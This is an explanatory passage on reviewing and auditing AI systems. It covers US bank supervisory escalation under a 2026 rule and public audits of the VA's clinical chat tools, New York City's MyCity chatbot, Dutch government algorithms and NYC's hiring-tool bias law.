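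The bank can require staff to copy the validators' short statement word for word, and to get the validators' agreement before using other wording outside the bank. An internal auditor can then pick ten statements about AI from board papers and advertisements and trace each one to a test.

### What readers take from careful wording

People may not understand the words even when they are copied exactly. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, varied the level of assurance on a company's report and the type of firm that gave it. Readers had more confidence when the assurance was reasonable rather than limited and came from a large accounting firm rather than a specialist consultant. This suggests that readers can respond to the level of assurance and that a famous name may also influence them. It doesn't show that they understood how much work each level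 involved.

Words for probability cause similar trouble. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, recalled in a 1964 essay that colleagues had agreed to describe an invasion as a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports how readers in 24 countries and 17 languages understood phrases such as "very likely". The test sentences came from the UN's climate science panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as 10% or less. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Those who saw the numerical range beside each phrase came closer to the panel's definitions than those who had a table of definitions to consult.

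Neither experiment concerned AI, but the second supports an easy remedy. A validator who thinks a data leak is "very unlikely" should put the probability range in the same sentence, not in a glossary. The bank can also test a summary on a dozen managers before it goes to the board, asking them how many bad answers a month are consistent with the test results and what would mean the advice is no longer valid. If five of them answer "none" to the first question, the summary needs rewriting.

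### How American supervisors escalate a finding

Bank examiners show how serious a problem is through the type of message they send as well as its wording. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes a usual path from informal remarks to public orders, although the agency can skip steps. The table also includes minor violations of law, which follow a separate process.

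| Message | When examiners use it | What the bank must do | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too minor for formal criticism | Nothing | No |
| "Other violation" | A breach of banking law that doesn't lead to formal criticism or enforcement | Correct the breach | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | A serious financial risk or a substantive breach of banking law | Take corrective action, with the board's attention | No |
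| Memorandum of understanding | Usually, failure to correct an MRA about financial harm in time | Carry out the agreed corrections | Usually not |
| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive breach of law, or a breach of an earlier order | Obey, or face court enforcement and possible fines | Usually |

The refund finding would probably be a supervisory observation, because $340 a month wouldn't threaten a bank's finances. The OCC manual tells examiners to state in writing that the bank needn't act on an observation. They normally send it to executives rather than the board, and may not include it in the examination report or track what the bank does about it. They can't turn it into an MRA just because the bank ignored it. So a board that wants to know about observations should have internal audit collect them.

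### The 2026 rule on formal criticism

These distinctions come from a rule that the OCC and the FDIC issued on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November, according to the Federal Register (2026). An "unsafe or unsound practice" must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to harm them or to create a material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund.

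The standard for an MRA is lower. Examiners may issue one if they could reasonably expect such harm under current or foreseeable conditions, even if it isn't yet likely. They may also issue one for an actual breach of banking law, but intend to do so only for substantive breaches, such as repeated ones or those that require more than minimal compensation. Harm to a bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects the bank's finances.

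According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), the Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. By March, the OCC had already begun reviewing outstanding matters requiring attention (MRAs) that hadn't yet led to enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

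In PYMNTS's *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices*, OCC head Jonathan Gould defends the emphasis on material financial risks, arguing that "check-the-box compliance" can distract examiners and bank executives from risks that could cause a bank to fail. The OCC and FDIC cite the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and others as evidence that supervisors need this focus. They also expect a single written standard to make examiners more consistent.

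The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that this will save banks more than $100 million a year, or about $100,000 on average for each of the 986 institutions it supervises. It accepts that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and raise their eventual cost, but considers this unlikely.

Critics who commented on the draft argued that poor policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this was inconsistent with their supervisory experience. The critics' argument is strong for generative AI, because a bank that has used AI agents for only a year has few past losses that an examiner could use to show that harm is foreseeable.

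The rule still lets examiners cite some technical weaknesses. The agencies give the example of unsupported operating systems and poor patching, which attackers could exploit to seriously harm a bank. An examiner could make a similar argument about an agent that can move large sums and that outsiders can manipulate. That argument would be much harder to make about a chatbot that misquotes fees, because harm to customers counts only if it also threatens the bank's soundness or breaks the law.

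Even a breach of consumer law may not be enough for an MRA. Suppose a language model gives rejected borrowers the wrong reasons in 300 letters. The rule treats the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a banking law, so an examiner could issue an MRA to a small bank. But the OCC and the FDIC won't issue MRAs for breaches of federal consumer financial law at insured banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress made the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau mainly responsible for supervising those banks under such laws.

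The rule also depends on words for probability. According to OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), "likely" excludes harm that is "merely possible". Some commenters wanted a minimum percentage, such as 10% or 51%. The agencies refused, arguing that such figures would rest on subjective assumptions and give "a false sense of precision". That is a fair objection to calculating the chance that a particular bank will suffer harm, but without even a rough range, one examiner may apply "likely" at 30% and another only above 50%.

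Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, led lawmakers who opposed the draft in February. According to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*, they argued that examiners would have to ignore unlikely catastrophic risks. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they also objected that the draft set no clear expectations for judging whether harm was "material".

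Suppose an AI payment agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a loss that would ruin a bank. Most people wouldn't call that loss "likely", so the lawmakers' argument is strong against the definition of an unsafe practice. It is weaker against the MRA standard, because the agencies say "reasonably foreseeable" can cover more than the most likely outcome. The agencies believe this standard would have let examiners criticise Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022. That judgment is easier to make now that the bank has failed, and the rule still excludes "speculative" concerns.

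Warren renewed the objection in October, this time because of AI, when she called for the limits to be scrapped, as Law360 reported. PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) reports that Warren is expected to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms. A chair can hold hearings and question regulators but can't repeal a rule alone. Congress would have to pass a measure overturning it, and President Trump could veto that measure.

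### Confidentiality and pressure

MRAs are confidential, like examination reports. Confidentiality lets the bank speak frankly to examiners and keeps details of weaknesses away from attackers, but examiners' files can leak. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that American regulators will limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it on banks' premises. They will also tell banks about a data compromise within 72 hours.

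A reviewer inside the bank can put the exact wording of a successful attack in a restricted annex. The main report should still state that the attack worked, which version it worked on and whether the bank has fixed the fault, because the board most needs this information.

Confidential findings are also easier to soften, because few people can compare the drafts. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Fed had sidelined examiners after bank executives complained. Some examiners reportedly took policy changes by the Fed's Michelle Bowman to mean that they shouldn't be tough on banks. Warren and other senators wrote to Bowman after the report, according to Banking Dive, but included the caveat "if the reporting is accurate". Even so, examiners who believe such a report may soften their findings without anyone asking them to.

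Within a bank, reviewers may come under pressure to use more "balanced" wording, such as replacing "staff missed 19 of 50 planted errors" with "opportunities exist to enhance the approval process". Owners should be able to challenge a finding, because reviewers make mistakes. If two of the missed "errors" turn out to have been correct refunds, the reviewer should change the figure to 17 of 48. If the owner simply dislikes the figure, the reviewer can keep it and print the owner's objection beside it.

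## What published reviews have found and missed

Examiners' findings about banks stay confidential, so much of the public record comes from auditors of government bodies, who normally publish their reports. These reports describe what the auditors examined, what they found and how the organisation responded, but contain much less information about how often the systems fail.

### Chat tools in veterans' health care

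Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, may enter patients' information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In June 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, published its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, which reports on how clinicians use the tools. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, interviewed leaders, and looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared in an app. They classed 79 of the prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising patients' care.

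The main finding was that VA hadn't classed its chat tools as high-impact, a risk tier for which federal policy required testing before deployment, monitoring and extra human oversight. VA had put Ambient AI Scribe, a tool it was piloting that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, in that tier. Most of the clinical prompts asked the chat tools to do similar work, so VA had in effect rated the product instead of its uses. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may go into a patient's record.

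The inspectors also searched VA's patient-safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record showed that a chat tool had drafted it. Suppose AI errors contributed to 100 incidents in a year, staff reported one in ten of them, and one report in 20 mentioned the AI. A search would still have a 61% chance of finding no mention.

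The VA Office of Inspector General's published method doesn't include testing the tools' answers. For error rates, the office cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation, which found a fabrication rate of 1.5%. Of those fabrications, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. These figures show that the danger is realistic, but VA's tools and prompts could produce more or fewer errors.

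On 15 January, before its full report, the VA Office of Inspector General published a warning (*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In response, VA gave its patient-safety centre a seat on an AI committee and began planning an AI category for safety reports. It later accepted all three recommendations, one of them only "in principle", and set a target of April 2027 for completing them, 18 months after the review began. In the meantime, VA has enabled web search in Copilot Chat, so clinicians already use a different system from the one the inspectors examined.

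The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used prompts that others had evaluated, and checked the output against the originals. VA hadn't required its clinicians to do either. One of VA's AI leaders said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", which reflects a federal policy of removing unnecessary bureaucracy. But that policy also requires safeguards proportionate to the risk, and an individual doctor is poorly placed to measure a prompt's error rate.

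### Testing and comparing systems in Singapore

Singapore's 2025 pilot, which paired organisations with specialist testers, took nearly the opposite approach. The AI Verify Foundation's ground rules required an outside organisation to run technical tests on an application that was live or intended to go live. Checks of process compliance did not qualify. A tester could find that an application invents facts, but would have no reason to ask whether staff had a way to report it. The lack of a way to report such errors was the main gap at VA.

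The organisers concluded that testing needs human experts at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to Singapore EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This fits the evidence that AI graders can miss faults or raise false alarms. The pilot also fed into IMDA's voluntary testing guide. At first the guide covered four risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists as fabrication, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. Since July 2025, a permanent scheme has continued to pair deployers with testers, as the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes.

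One of the pilot's aims was to help create a market for outside testing. Organisations that put their applications forward for such tests are probably more careful than most, so the pilot is better evidence of how to test applications than of how often they fail.

The 2024 thematic review by Singapore's financial supervisor, MAS, examined one subject, the management of AI, and compared practices across several banks. A supervisor can use such a review to turn the better banks' practices into expectations for everyone, but the process is slow. The guidelines that grew out of this review take effect about three years after it.

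### A chatbot that told businesses to break the law

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it gave illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told reporters businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

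It is hard to establish what checks New York City made before launching its chatbot. When the city's auditor asked, the technology office produced a one-page summary of a 2023 test. According to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. Julia Stoyanovich, quoted in NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, called the software "unproven". The lack of a detailed record supports that description, though it doesn't prove that nobody tested the chatbot properly. The attitude of those involved is clearer, since a contractor told a public panel that "How do we get to yes?" was the question in every conversation with the responsible commissioner.

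A short test would probably have exposed the problem. Someone who knows the city's labour and housing rules could have written 30 questions with clear answers, such as what the minimum wage is and whether a shop may refuse cash. If the chatbot got 10% of such questions wrong, the test would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one mistake. The testers wouldn't have needed access to the model, since the reporters found the errors through the public web page. The city could then have limited the chatbot to simpler subjects, such as finding the right permit form, while it worked on the rest.

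The city left the chatbot online after the reports, according to *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). It added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

The NYC Comptroller tested the chatbot again for the audit published in December 2025. The auditors asked ordinary questions, questions from the earlier news reports and questions in other languages. When they asked about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It couldn't help with a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The technology office's own staff had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it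 failed to answer 23.

The city and its auditor also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy, which the technology office put at over 95%. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked, and calculated a range of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The gap was even wider for customer feedback. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback (50 out of 70), while the city reported around 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 out of 2,200.

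The city counted everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only the few users who responded, and unhappy users may be more likely to respond. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot's answers were wrong. Grading a random sample of answers would have been more informative. If 10% of 300 sampled answers had been wrong, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 percentage points. The auditors acknowledged that their own test results couldn't be projected to all of the chatbot's answers.

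The technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for flaws. More than two years after launch, it had no plans to move the chatbot out of "beta" testing. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and singled out ending it as a way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first reports. The audit had come out only weeks before, but The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a member of the mayor's transition team got the idea from the news coverage. The audit may have helped, but there is no direct evidence of this.

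### Two older regimes

There were two earlier efforts, though neither concerned generative AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed systems for tasks ranging from matching traffic fines with addresses to predicting where crime would occur. The auditors looked at governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important point.

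The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, found that six of the nine algorithms it audited failed and that the three that passed were technically simple. The agency responsible for identity documents had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs. The contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the agency couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. Most of the organisations hadn't looked for bias, so the auditors couldn't rule it out, which is a much weaker finding than that an algorithm discriminates.

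The government used this distinction to defend the police's crime-prediction system. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), a record of parliamentary questions, the justice minister replied that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's measures effective, and argued that the police had taken most of the others but not documented them well enough. The police kept using the system, although the minister asked them to check it again for bias. In a later answer in the Tweede Kamer (2022), the government also objected that the auditors had applied general privacy law where a separate law on police data governed the system. Auditors can avoid some of these arguments by settling which law applies before they start.

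The police have since abandoned the system. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (2026) explains that the system's practical value was unclear and that bringing it up to current standards was not worth the cost. The minister attributed the decision to the police's own quality programme, which began long after the audit. The answers add that the police had received no reports of actual discrimination. But residents would seldom know that an algorithm had influenced a patrol, so few could have reported that it discriminated.

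Stopping a system can also do harm. The Dutch benefits office had used a model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. It stopped in 2020 because the model didn't meet privacy law, and the privacy regulator found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. That was a good reason to stop, but the office then needed more staff to do the same checking. A reviewer who recommends a shutdown should ask what will replace the system.

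After the 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations still didn't know whether they met expectations, in some cases because no one had set any goals.

New York City's Local Law 144 tried to make audits routine. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants has needed an independent bias audit from the previous year, and has had to publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group and gender:

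$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The rules leave auditors to decide much of the rest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or how to interpret the evidence.

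Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably better than those of tools without published audits.

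In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office is separate from the city comptroller's, judged enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the city agency had found one. A summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

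The agency committed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but that commitment may not lead to much. The state's August follow-up on an earlier audit of the city's AI governance found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026).

### Missing records and demonstrated harm

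These reviews found many missing safeguards and some faulty outputs, but little direct evidence of harm to people. The table lists what the reviewers established, what they left open, and what evidence could resolve it.

| Case | Established | Still unknown | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA chat tools | Clinicians used them without the safeguards that VA applies to a similar tool | How many notes contain errors that affect care | Label AI-drafted notes, then compare a random sample with recordings of the visits |
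| MyCity chatbot | It answered inconsistently, and the record of early tests was thin | How many owners acted on a wrong answer | Contact a sample of users who received one |
| Dutch police system | The police had too few documented checks for bias | Whether it directed patrols unfairly | Compare its forecasts with a survey of crime victims |
| New York's hiring law | The city agency missed potential violations | Whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly | Compare selection rates before and after a tool's first audit |

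Missing records still matter, because VA can't find the patients affected by a bad prompt if it doesn't know which notes the prompt produced. But an organisation can more easily dismiss a finding about paperwork than a demonstrated fault, as the Dutch minister's reply illustrates. Dutch justice inspectors had stronger evidence in another case, which didn't involve generative AI. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that they found errors in the tools the probation service used to assess the risk of reoffending. Where reviewers can test outputs, a few confirmed failures can make a finding about missing safeguards much harder to ignore.

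The published cases are also not a random sample. The Dutch auditors chose their nine algorithms partly by risk and impact. Suppose a government has 100 algorithms, of which ten are high-risk. If 70% of the high-risk ones and 10% of the others would fail an audit, 16 of the 100 would fail. Auditors who picked nine of the high-risk ones would expect about six failures, the number the Dutch auditors found. Even if the Dutch auditors had chosen their nine at random, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 30% to 93%.

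Other selection effects, like those in supervised trials, make systems look better. A company that privately finds a serious fault has little reason to publish it. This also hides what reviews achieve, because the public doesn't hear about chatbots that validators stopped before launch.

### Do reviewed systems fail less often?

The VA, MyCity and Dutch reviews don't show whether reviews improve AI systems, because they don't compare reviewed systems with similar unreviewed ones. The small trials of Kim and colleagues' assurance procedure also lacked this comparison. The MyCity review comes closest to a before-and-after test, since auditors repeated questions that had produced bad answers in 2024. But journalists had prompted the changes in between, when the city corrected some answers and, according to The Markup, appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. Refusing more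 questions can reduce the number of illegal answers without making a chatbot more useful.

There is better evidence that reviews change what organisations do. VA's AI leaders began working with the patient-safety centre after the inspectors raised their concerns. This will probably prevent some errors, but nobody can tell how many until VA measures the error rate.

Comparing raw incident counts for reviewed and unreviewed systems would be misleading. Organisations tend to review their riskiest systems, which would probably fail more often anyway. A review may also improve the logs, so that staff notice more failures. Suppose a reviewed system fails 20 times a year and staff notice 80% of the failures, while an unreviewed one fails 40 times and staff notice 25%. The reviewed system would have 16 recorded failures and the unreviewed one 10, even though the reviewed system fails half as often.

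A supervisor or a large government could test more fairly whether reviews reduce serious failures by choosing at random which systems to review first. It might review a random half of 400 medium-risk systems this year and the rest next year. If 20% of unreviewed systems have a serious failure within a year and a review halves that rate, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bank with 140 uses of AI would have too few to run such a study alone.

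It would be wrong to leave systems that can move money or affect a patient's treatment unreviewed for the sake of an experiment. For those systems, the lottery could assign either a review based on documents and interviews, as at VA, or one that also tests the outputs. Graders who don't know which review each system had could then check the same number of randomly chosen outputs from each, so that better logging in one group wouldn't make its results look worse.
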